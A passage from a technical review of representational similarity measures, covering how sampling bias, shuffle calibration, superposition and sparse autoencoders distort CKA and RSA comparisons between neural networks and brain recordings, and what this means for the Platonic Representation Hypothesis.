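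Because the error depends on the participation ratio, it can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a study compares all the units in a network layer with 200 neurons from each of two brain regions. A region with a participation ratio of 30 and a true CKA of 0.7 with the layer would score about 0.65, while a region with a participation ratio of 300 and a true CKA of 0.9 would score only about 0.57.

### Accurate distances, inaccurate scores

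The score of 0.40 seems to conflict with the earlier finding that random sampling preserves distances quite well. With 200 random channels, the typical error in a squared distance is $\sqrt{2/200}$, or 10%.

The answer is that 10% is a large error when the distances hardly differ. In the synthetic test that Chun and colleagues used, the inputs come from a 300-dimensional Gaussian distribution and each unit computes a random weighted sum of the 300 coordinates. The true squared distances between inputs then vary by only $\sqrt{2/300}$, or about 8%, around their average. If a researcher draws two separate samples of 200 units from this system, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of squared distances is about

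$$\frac{2/300}{2/300+2/200}=0.4.$$

RSA with a Pearson correlation fails in the same way as CKA. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma bounds the error in each distance as a fraction of that distance, but both scores depend on the differences between distances.

Each new set of 500 simulated voxels in the brain imaging section gave almost the same RDM, probably because the distances between the photographs varied much more. With a participation ratio of 10 and 500 channels, the formula gives a score of 0.98 for identical geometries.

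### Leaving out a unit's pair with itself

Chun and colleagues correct the denominator by averaging only over pairs of different units:

$$\frac{1}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}c_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

Their full estimator also leaves out terms in which the same input appears more than once, for reasons explained below. In the synthetic test, it recovered the true score of 1 even from small samples of units, while the scores from the widely used estimator that corrects only for the number of inputs matched the formula above. The new estimator still has a small bias, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased, and sampling error can push its scores above 1.

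The researchers then tested the estimators on recordings from two monkeys that had viewed thousands of photographs. Each animal had about 1,000 electrodes across V1 and two later visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). When the researchers split one area's electrodes in one animal into two random groups, the true CKA between the groups should have been 1 on average. The older estimators gave much lower scores that rose with the number of electrodes, while the new one gave scores close to 1 even with few electrodes.

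Between the two animals, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. Two image-recognition networks also matched IT less well than V1, but this alone doesn't make them worse models of IT. The match between the animals fell by a similar factor, so the networks came about equally close to the animal-to-animal level in all three areas.

In V1, different object categories also looked clearly different in geometry under the older estimator, as if this early area already separated objects by meaning. The corrected score stayed near 1, showing no sign of that separation.

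The correction assumes that the electrodes are a random sample of the area. Electrode arrays cover small patches of cortex, so some of the difference between the animals may come from where the surgeons placed the arrays.

### Too few texts raise the score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied the opposite error. Suppose two unrelated systems have $d_x$ and $d_y$ units, all uncorrelated and with variance 1 (white data). The true covariance between any unit of one system and any unit of the other is 0. But when a researcher estimates it from $n$ inputs, chance makes its expected square $1/(n-1)$. Adding up all $d_xd_y$ pairs gives what Gröger and colleagues call the null interaction energy:

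$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\widetilde C\|_F^2=\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1},$$

where $\widetilde C$ is the table of estimated covariances. This is CKA's numerator, apart from a constant that cancels.

Now let both systems have $d$ units. Within one system, the table of covariances has $d$ diagonal entries of about 1 and roughly $d^2$ other entries whose squares average about $1/n$, so its sum of squares is about $d+d^2/n$. With $r=d/n$, the score for two unrelated systems is therefore about

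$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

It is 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs, and 0.8 for two layers of 4,096 units and 1,024 texts. The same formula, with $n-1$ in place of $n$, gives the 0.9995 mentioned earlier for tables with three tokens.

Real layers are not white, and a few directions usually carry much of the variance. Repeating the derivation for unequal variances gives

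$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/\gamma_x)(1+n/\gamma_y)}},$$

so the participation ratio matters and not the number of units as such. Two layers with 4,096 units but a participation ratio of 50 have a baseline of only about 0.05 with 1,024 texts. A researcher can't look up the null baseline from the width of a model.

The score is also inflated when the layers are truly related. In white data with a true CKA of 0.25, the expected score is about $(0.25+r)/(1+r)$, which is 0.63 when $r=1$ and 0.92 when $r=8$. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a similar example with a fixed number of inputs, the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value.

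This again happens because something is paired with itself, this time an input. An input's inner product with itself is about $d$, but with a different input it is typically only about $\sqrt d$. The table of inner products for each system therefore has large entries on the diagonal, and these count as agreement in CKA. Pairing an input with itself inflates both the numerator and the denominator, whereas pairing a unit with itself inflates only the denominator.

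Debiased CKA, which the previous section introduced, removes the diagonal. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the two tables of inner products with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a vector of ones. Song and colleagues showed in 2012 that an unbiased version of the numerator is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right].$$

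The last two terms perform the centering, and the denominator applies the same expression to each table paired with itself. The score for unrelated systems can then fall slightly below 0.

Both kinds of small sample can occur together. These are the approximate scores for the earlier synthetic system, with a participation ratio of 300, 200 sampled units in each system and only 200 inputs:

| Estimator | Identical geometry | No relationship |
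|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Corrected for few inputs | 0.40 | 0 |
| Corrected for few inputs and few units | 1 | 0 |

Correcting only for the inputs moves the score for identical systems further from its true value, because the two errors had partly canceled each other. The correction is still an improvement because a score of 0 now means no relationship.

Other measures respond differently to a small number of inputs. RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance, and its score for unrelated data stayed near 0 at every width in simulations by Gröger and colleagues. Nearest-neighbor overlap is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbors that two systems have in common. Two random sets of $k$ neighbors out of $n-1$ candidates share $k^2/(n-1)$ members on average, so the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, this baseline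 is about 0.01 at any layer width.

### The best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all pairs and report the highest score. Two networks with 32 and 24 layers have 768 pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average even with no real relationship. The similarity between neighboring layers reduces this effect, but deeper networks still have more pairs and therefore more chances of a high score. Reporting the highest score also tends to favor layers with a high null baseline.

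The best-layer CKA scores for color words in the previous section have this problem. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers to choose from and Gemma-2-2B has 26, so a small difference between their scores means little. Choosing the best layer can't explain why Gemma-2-2B scored so much lower with the last token than with averaging, because the number of layers was the same in both cases.

Gröger and colleagues handle both problems by shuffling the inputs:

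1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $s$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its vector for one text is matched with the other network's vector for a different text. Use the same shuffle in all layers, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this at least 200 times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if this is negative.

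A highest score of 0.62 with a threshold of 0.50 is corrected to 0.24. Shuffling leaves each network's own geometry unchanged, so the threshold reflects its width and participation ratio. The search for the highest score has to be repeated in every shuffle. When the researchers instead corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, that result still rose with the number of layers. The method works for any similarity score, and it takes little compute for CKA because a shuffle only rearranges an existing table of inner products. For one pair of layers, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds on an old consumer graphics card.

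The rescaling in the last step is not always exact for ordinary CKA. It recovers the true 0.25 in the white example above. But if one system's participation ratio is four times the number of inputs and the other's is a quarter of it, the formulas above imply a calibrated score that is only two thirds of the true CKA. A model that gets wider while its comparison partner stays the same could therefore lose calibrated similarity even if the true CKA doesn't change. Debiased CKA doesn't have this problem.

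Shuffling also doesn't correct for agreement based on an irrelevant property, such as text length. As the section on averaging showed, two unrelated networks can both arrange texts by length. Shuffling destroys that agreement, so the shuffled baseline lacks it and the calibrated score still includes it. Shuffling only among texts of similar length would avoid this. Gröger and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted shuffle when inputs come in groups, such as several captions of the same image.

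### Which correction to use

If a researcher reads every unit in a layer, the units are not a sample, and the terms that pair a unit with itself are a legitimate part of the layer's geometry. The researcher still needs to correct for the number of inputs and for the search over layers.

Gröger and colleagues tested the estimator from Chun and colleagues on synthetic systems that shared a signal but had independent noise in every unit. It stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA and their own calibrated score, and they concluded that it doesn't address the main source of inflation. The lower scores are right for the particular units tested, but the estimator may instead measure similarity over the whole population of units. With infinitely many such units, the noise would average out of the inner products between different inputs and only the shared signal would remain, so a score near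 1 is right for the population.

Both corrections matter whether a researcher keeps only some units or projects the layer onto a few hundred random directions. Projection is safer because each random direction includes a contribution from every unit. A random sample of 200 units out of 4,096 has an 86% chance of missing all three "rogue" units, and no correction can restore them if it does.

When a study compares two versions of the same network using the same sampled units, the numerator also contains pairs of a unit with itself, so it needs the same correction as the denominator. Studies of artificial networks can often avoid the problem by using every unit. Inner products are sums over units, so a program can add them up one block of units at a time without holding the whole layer in memory.

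### Are networks converging on one representation?

These corrections matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from text or images. Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

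More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, which raises uncorrected scores. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of language and vision models, and measured how strongly similarity correlated with language ability before and after calibration:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
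| Neighbor overlap, 10 neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, 100 neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models. The paper concludes that networks converge on local neighborhoods (which inputs lie close together) but not on global geometry, and calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The global trend weakened but persisted on at least one measure, with a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs also remained more similar than chance on global measures, but the claim that this similarity grows with ability lost support. Width can't be the whole explanation, because debiased CKA has no width baseline to remove and still lost its trend. The search over layers is the other possible cause.

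Huh's team, which proposed the hypothesis, had not relied heavily on CKA. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the team saw only a weak trend with it and proposed neighbor overlap instead. Gröger and colleagues contacted Huh's team before publishing, and Brbić called the response "very constructive", according to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from their university, EPFL. Isola and Cheung, from Huh's team, have since used debiased CKA and shuffled pairs themselves, in the comparison of prompt and reply tokens described in the previous section.

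Koepke and colleagues dispute the local result too. Among 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, and they may be quite different from it if the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a language model's neighbors and a vision model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. This control is somewhat generous, because one pair was two sizes of the same language model, but it shows that high overlap is possible in a dense collection.

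When the number of neighbors was kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap between language and vision was stable as the collection grew. Text and image models therefore seem to agree on broad categories and differ on finer distinctions. Using more inputs makes CKA more accurate, but it also makes neighbor overlap a stricter test if the number of neighbors is fixed.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the calibration but argue that the important contrast is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted how many links two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also increased with the models' ability. When they also required the shared links to have closely matching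 lengths, similarity fell and the trend flattened, both for the trees and for nearest neighbors.

The result about distances is convincing, but the tree may not be a very global measure. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, so these links make up at least half of it. That may be why the tree overlap and the neighbor overlap correlated at 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

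Scaling may also be an inefficient way to align text and image models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained encoders learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs reflect the same underlying states of the world. A text encoder trained along these lines, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 for alignment with vision models, compared with 0.154 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Next-token prediction doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary language models will converge fully.

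The evidence is stronger when both networks are language models. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's hidden state for a word such as "France", rotated and rescaled it, and inserted it into another model, replacing that model's state for "Germany". Across 12 models, the second model then gave the answer for France in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when the inserted state was the second model's own state for "France". Maps more flexible than rotation and rescaling rarely did better.

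A few days later, Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, treated this as confirmation of the whole hypothesis. But the experiment tested only factual recall in language models, which learn from overlapping text. It did not test whether text and image models share a geometry. A rotation can also map the directions needed for recall from one model to the other even if the models differ in many other directions.

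## Why can two networks with the same features look different?

As the first section noted, the activity of a layer in superposition is already a measurement of its features, with weights set by training. The layer has more features than units, so the features' directions must overlap. Two networks could represent exactly the same features but overlap them differently. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculate how much this lowers standard similarity scores.

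Their model describes each input by a vector $z$ of $n$ features, such as how much a text is about cats. The layer's activity is

$$y=Az,$$

where $A$ has one row for each of the $m$ units and one column for each feature, with $m<n$. Each column is the direction of one feature.

### The scores compare encodings

For two inputs $i$ and $j$, the inner product of the activity vectors is

$$y_i\cdot y_j=z_i^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_j=z_i^{\top}G\,z_j,\qquad G=A^{\top}A.$$

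Each entry of $G$ is the inner product of two feature directions, so $G$ shows how much each pair of features overlaps. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines a linear representation as being in superposition if this matrix has no inverse.

Liu and colleagues assume that the features are white (uncorrelated, with variance 1) and have mean zero. If networks $a$ and $b$ see the same inputs, the average product of matching inner products is then

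$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i^{\top}G_az_j)(z_j^{\top}G_bz_i)\big]=\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b).$$

This is the numerator of linear CKA, apart from a constant that cancels. With many inputs, the whole score becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\|G_a\|_F\,\|G_b\|_F}.$$

The features themselves no longer appear, leaving only the cosine between the two tables of overlaps. The paper's version of RSA, which correlates inner products rather than distances, has the same limit.

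The effect can appear with only three features and two units. Suppose each input contains exactly one of the features "cat", "dog" and "car", with a value of 1 or −1. One network represents "cat" as $(1,0)$, "dog" as $(0,1)$ and "car" as $(0.71,0.71)$. The other uses the same three directions but represents "cat" as $(0.71,0.71)$, "dog" as $(1,0)$ and "car" as $(0,1)$. In both networks, the direction of the activity identifies the feature. But "cat" and "dog" are at right angles in the first network and 45 degrees apart in the second, so the CKA between the networks is 0.8 instead of 1.

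### A thousand features in a hundred units

To get a number for larger networks, Liu and colleagues draw the entries of both encodings independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected numerator is then $m^2n\sigma^4$, and the expected value of $\|G\|_F^2$ is $mn(m+n+1)\sigma^4$. Their ratio is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

With 1,000 features in 100 units, this is about 0.09, even though the two networks have identical features. Simulations with 1,000 features and 200 pairs of random encodings at each size closely matched the theory.

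The score is low partly because the inputs have little in common. Suppose each input has 10 active features with values of 1 or −1, and every feature's direction has length 1. About 90% of pairs of inputs share no active feature, so the inner product of their features is zero. Across all pairs, the variance of these inner products is $10\cdot10/1000=0.1$. Overlap between the directions of different features adds random errors with a variance of $10\cdot10/100=1$. The two networks share only the variance of 0.1, which as a fraction of the total is $0.1/(0.1+1)$, again about 0.09.

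If two inputs shared five features with the same signs, their inner product would be 5, far above the typical error of 1, and both networks would represent them as similar. Networks with unrelated encodings can therefore give similar inner products for close pairs but different ones for all the others. A collection with many closely related inputs would produce a higher score.

Random Gaussian weights lower the score in this model even without compression, because they stretch some directions more than others and CKA is sensitive to stretching. With 1,000 units for 1,000 features, the formula gives only 0.5, even though a linear map could recover every feature exactly. If the units' weight vectors were instead at right angles to each other and equally long, the expected score would be $m/n$, which is 1 for 1,000 units and 0.1 for 100. At tenfold compression, then, nearly all of the loss comes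 from compression.

### Why the features survive

Compressing 1,000 numbers into 100 normally loses information, because infinitely many feature vectors produce the same activity vector. Sparsity can prevent this loss. If two inputs each have at most 10 active features, they differ in at most 20 features. If $A$ never maps a nonzero difference of this kind to zero, each activity vector comes from only one feature vector with 10 or fewer active features.

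Compressed sensing is the theory of finding that explanation. A standard method picks, from all the feature vectors that would produce the observed activity, the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value:

$$\hat z=\arg\min_{z'}\ \|z'\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad Az'=y.$$

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the classical result that, with a suitable encoding, this recovers every vector with $k$ active features out of $n$ if the number of units is at least a constant times $k\ln(n/k)$. Liu and colleagues use $k\ln(n/k)$ as their recovery threshold but note that the true threshold may differ by a constant factor. For 10 active features out of 1,000, their threshold is about 46 units. A layer with 100 units has about twice that many, so its features are probably recoverable despite the CKA of 0.09.

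But "recoverable" here means recoverable by a search over possible explanations, which a linear probe cannot do. The simplest linear readout takes the inner product of the activity with each feature's direction. If all 10 active features have the value 1, interference from other active features gives each reading a standard deviation of about 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the readout would correctly identify nine or ten of the active features but also mark about 56 of the 990 inactive ones as active.

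Garg and colleagues prove that the number of units needed for a linear readout that works on every sparse input grows almost with the square of $k$, because in the worst case the interference from all $k$ features has the same sign. In typical cases, much of the interference cancels. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that about $k\log n$ units are then enough, but the constant is large. In this example, the bound implies that about 850 units are enough to keep the error below 0.5 in every feature of a given input with 95% probability, if there is no other noise.

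### A severe case

The formula for random encodings gives almost the same result as the unit-sampling formula from the previous section. For 100 units sampled from each of two identical systems with a participation ratio of 1,000, the unit-sampling formula gives 0.0910 and the random-encoding formula gives 0.0908. They agree because the synthetic systems that Chun and colleagues used to test their formula also had units with random Gaussian weights. In effect, each of Liu and colleagues' random networks is a sample of 100 units from the same infinite population. The corrected estimator from Chun and colleagues should therefore return a score near 1 for these networks without any attempt to recover the features.

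The connection also shows what happens when the features have unequal variances. Repeating the calculation for random encodings gives $m/(m+\gamma+1)$, where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the features:

| Participation ratio | CKA with 100 units | CKA with 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.997 |

If a few directions carry most of the variance, unrelated encodings hardly lower the score. They lower it most when the features are white, because white features have the highest participation ratio possible for their number.

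A high score can be just as uninformative about individual features. If the two 100-unit networks with a CKA of 0.09 are each given one more unit that sums all 1,000 features, this unit has so much variance that CKA rises to about 0.99. The other 100 units are no more alike than they were, and a probe that ignores the extra unit reads each feature exactly as well as before. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare language models trained from 30 random starts, likewise cautions that the score does not identify which features two models share.

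Real features are correlated as well as unequal, so networks are less likely to encode them independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. When units were scarce, or when training penalized large weights, the autoencoders gave similar directions to words that occur together. This overlap helped with reconstruction, as when activity for "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle.

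Such correlations push different networks toward the same table of overlaps. The clearest case is a linear autoencoder, whose optimal $G$ is the projection onto the directions of greatest variance in the data. Two linear autoencoders trained to the optimum on the same data would have the same $G$ and a CKA of 1, regardless of how many features they represented per unit. Nonlinear networks can arrange the same features in different ways. Prieto and colleagues trained nonlinear autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. The autoencoders kept the circle when they had fewer than 6 units, but arranged the features in opposing pairs when they had 6 to 10.

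Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independent Gaussian encodings are a worst case and that networks with similar inductive biases may have related encodings. Some evidence suggests that trained vision models do. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) found that a single linear layer could translate image representations from one model to another surprisingly well, even when the models were quite different. With independent encodings and tenfold compression, the best linear map would explain only 10% of the variance.

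The paper also suggests that larger models score as more similar because they compress their features less. That would follow naturally from the theory, but the calibrated scores in the previous section cast doubt on whether similarity increases with model size.

### Fewer shared features, higher score

If all pairs of networks lost the same share of their similarity, researchers could still rank them. But the loss depends on how strongly each network compresses its features. Suppose two networks have $l$ features each and share a fraction $u$ of them. With independent Gaussian encodings in $m_a$ and $m_b$ units, the expected score is approximately

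$$u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a}{m_a+l+1}\cdot\frac{m_b}{m_b+l+1}}.$$

If each network has 1,000 features, of which 50 are active at a time, the recovery threshold is about 150 units. Two networks with 449 and 150 units that share every feature would score 0.20, while two networks with 449 units each that share only 70% of their features would score 0.22. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where the networks shared between 70% and 100% of their features.

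In this model, the estimator from Chun and colleagues would restore the right order, because its expected score is approximately $u$. However, it relies on the units being random mixtures of the features, which training may not produce.

Ranking networks by shared features also requires each network to have a definite set of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which a network has one. Suppose that some dictionary describes every activity vector exactly with at most $K$ active features, that sparse combinations of its directions remain distinguishable, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other dictionary can describe the vectors exactly with fewer active features per input, and a dictionary with fewer entries must use at least twice as many active features for some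 inputs. Real text surely doesn't contain every combination of features, so for language models the theorem makes a unique set of features plausible but not certain.

### Recovering the features with sparse autoencoders

With random encodings, it is unclear whether any practical method can recover the features, so Liu and colleagues trained encodings together with a matching decoder. The decoder applied a linear map and kept only the $k$ largest outputs (TopK). They trained each system to reconstruct 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at a time. They built pairs of these systems, training each member separately and from a different random start, then measured how well linear regression could predict one system's activity from the other's.

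As the number of units fell, the raw activities of the two systems became worse predictors of each other. But when the researchers replaced one system's activity with its recovered features, the explained variance stayed near 100% until the number of units fell below the recovery threshold (about 111 for 32 active features). The drop in raw prediction shows that trained encodings can diverge too. The recovery is less surprising, because the systems were trained to make it possible. Once the features are known, the other system's activity is by definition a linear function of them.

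A harder test used ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which were trained only on the activations, without the true features. They recovered much of the lost similarity and came close to the supervised systems when there were enough units. But these SAEs had the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which researchers don't know for a real network. SAEs trained on the same activations from a real network can also learn different features, as the next section discusses.

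### The test on DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues then studied two families of pretrained vision models: DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They compared 630 pairs of layers using 50,000 photographs, 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each pair, they trained two SAEs, each with 64 active latents and twice as many latents as its layer had units. They used linear regression to predict one layer's activity from either the other layer's activity or that layer's SAE latents. In most cases the latents gave better predictions, which they interpret as a sign of superposition.

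The way they trained the SAEs offers a simpler explanation. The latents of each model had to reconstruct that model's own activity and also the other model's. With $E_a$ for the encoder of layer $a$ and $D_b$ for the decoder of layer $b$, the training loss includes the error

$$\big\|\,y_b-D_b\,\mathrm{TopK}(E_a\,y_a)\big\|^2.$$

This is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to predict $y_b$ from $y_a$. The test then measures how well a linear map from that hidden layer predicts $y_b$. So it compares a nonlinear predictor, already trained on the target, with plain linear regression. Testing on new photographs rules out memorization but doesn't remove the nonlinear predictor's advantage. Any nonlinear relationship between the two models could produce the gain, whether or not they use superposition.

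The larger number of latents adds to the advantage by giving the predictor more nonlinear functions to combine. A layer of 768 units would have 1,536 latents. A gain was not guaranteed, because the limit of 64 active latents discards some of the original activity. Still, the training loss and the extra latents could together account for the whole gain. Training each SAE only on its own model would remove the main problem. Comparing the SAE with a hidden layer of the same width, trained on the same loss but without the sparsity limit, would show whether sparsity contributes anything.

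Similar work shows that the choice of joint training method alone can change the apparent agreement between networks more than threefold. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained shared latents for DINO and CLIP, using cross-reconstruction to push the latents toward common meanings. The concepts that the latents represented overlapped by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for an earlier joint training method. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to a rule that forces the same latents to be active in every model. Liu and colleagues did not use this rule.

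Vision transformers split an image into patches and add a CLS token, whose final state summarizes the whole image. Liu and colleagues read only this token, which probably limits the scope of their result more than it inflates the result. Patch tokens contain more local information, and their features might overlap more or less than the CLS token's. The abstract also mentions language models, but the experiments cover only vision models.

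Another comparison used the SAEs' reconstructions as targets instead of the real activity. The latents did better again, which the authors present as a positive control. Each reconstruction is by design a linear function of sparse latents, so this comparison checks that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is not evidence that DINO or CLIP satisfies them.

### Matching units and predicting brain scans

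Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, avoided the problem of joint training by fitting a separate SAE to each network. They also used a stricter similarity measure that pairs the units of one network with those of another and averages the correlations between paired units. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its best match in the other mixes $q$ features equally, their correlation is at most $1/\sqrt q$, or about 0.58 for three features.

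The matching score can fall without any superposition. With two features in two units, rotating them by 45 degrees lowers the score from 1 to 0.71, while CKA stays at 1. A higher matching score for SAE latents than for units therefore suggests that the features don't line up with individual units, but not that there are more features than units.

The researchers first trained small networks to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks with different random starts arranged their shared features differently, and nearly every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match. Replacing the units with SAE latents raised the matching score sharply in networks with 16 or 32 units but lowered it in those with 8, perhaps because the smallest networks had few features in common.

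Results were mixed in full-sized vision networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In a vision transformer, the latents matched better than the units in both a middle and a late layer. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, they matched better in the late layer but worse in the middle one. The paper suggests that middle layers may have simpler features with less superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. This is possible, but the experiment did not independently measure superposition to test it.

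With linear regression, predicting one network's units from the other's SAE latents generally worked better than predicting units from units. But predicting latents from latents worked worse in every comparison except the small networks with 32 units. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, this should have been the easiest prediction. Longon and colleagues attribute the result to reconstruction errors that accumulate over two SAEs and redundant latents that complicate the regression. Whatever the cause, the SAEs did not recover a common set of features cleanly enough for linear regression to show it.

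SAE latents also improved predictions of brain activity. The researchers used each network's late activity to predict voxel responses in higher visual areas, recorded with fMRI from four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs. For one person, the latents raised predictive accuracy by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for the vision transformer, and the other three showed similar patterns. The brain data don't need their own SAE because the regression can mix the latents in whatever way each voxel does.

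These SAEs were trained without brain data, so nothing in their training favored the target. But their features are nonlinear functions of the network's activity, which might predict the brain better for reasons other than superposition. Longon and colleagues concede that the SAEs may construct new representations rather than disentangle existing ones. As a partial check, they included SAEs with random weights, which control for the added width and sparsity but not for what a trained SAE learns about images.

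### Which geometry do later layers use?

The discussion so far treats the features as the real representation and the activity as a distorted view of it, but one can also argue that the activity is the real representation. The next layer of a network receives the activity, not a list of features, and begins by taking weighted sums of it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make a similar point about the brain. They consider information explicit if a linear decoder can extract it, in the sense that a single downstream neuron could read it out. On this view, a feature that takes an elaborate search to recover is hardly available to the network.

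Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give this argument a mathematical basis. Let $X$ be a table of centered activations with one row for each of $N$ inputs, and let $t$ be a list of target values, one per input. They choose readout weights $w$ to maximize

$$\frac1N\,t^{\top}Xw-\frac b2\|w\|^2,$$

which rewards agreement with the target and penalizes large weights. The best weights are $X^{\top}t/(Nb)$, so the readout is proportional to $XX^{\top}t$. A second network with activations $Y$ gives a readout proportional to $YY^{\top}t$. Averaged over random targets, the inner product of the two readouts is proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})$, the numerator of linear CKA. After normalization, CKA is exactly the average agreement between the two networks' readouts.

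A CKA of 0.09 therefore reflects a real difference. In the example with 1,000 features and 100 units, a readout of this kind for one feature picks up about ten times as much variance from the other features as from its own. This interference differs between the networks, so their readouts disagree even when both are for the same feature. To learn whether simple linear readouts of two networks would behave alike, a researcher should compare the networks' activity, because comparing SAE latents would overstate the similarity.

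But each network's later layers are trained to decode that network's own encoding, so two networks can use the same feature equally well through different directions. Later layers also include nonlinear units. A unit with a high threshold filters out most of the interference, because an inactive feature rarely produces as high a reading as an active one. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out the kind of repeated correction that recovers features a linear readout cannot, but the proof doesn't show whether trained language models do this.

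Liu and colleagues accept that the standard scores correctly measure linear similarity in activity coordinates, but they distinguish this from similarity of features. Neither kind of similarity necessarily determines what a network does. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent networks with different architectures solved the same task with similar dynamics but different representational geometries.

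## Do sparse autoencoders reveal the geometry or change it?

The previous section treated sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a way to recover features that different networks encode differently, but SAEs also introduce their own distortions into the measured geometry. Two inputs with similar network activations can have SAE latents that are far apart, and inputs with very different activations can have identical latents.

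An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a sparse code $z$, a list with one number per latent, most of them zero. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the hidden state:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the dictionary direction of one latent, usually scaled to length 1. The decoder sums the directions of the active latents, weighted by their strengths. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$. To keep the code sparse, some SAEs add an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the code's entries, which pushes them all toward zero. TopK SAEs instead keep only the $k$ largest entries. An SAE for one layer of GPT-2, which has 768 units, might have 16,384 latents with 64 active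 at a time.

### Codes, reconstructions and dictionary directions

An analyst can compare two inputs by their codes or by their reconstructions. The squared distance between reconstructions is

$$\|\hat h_1-\hat h_2\|^2=(z_1-z_2)^{\top}W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}W_{\text{dec}}\,(z_1-z_2),$$

while the squared distance between codes is just $\|z_1-z_2\|^2$. Code distance treats all latents as equally unrelated, even if their dictionary directions are nearly the same. Reconstruction distance takes the overlap into account.

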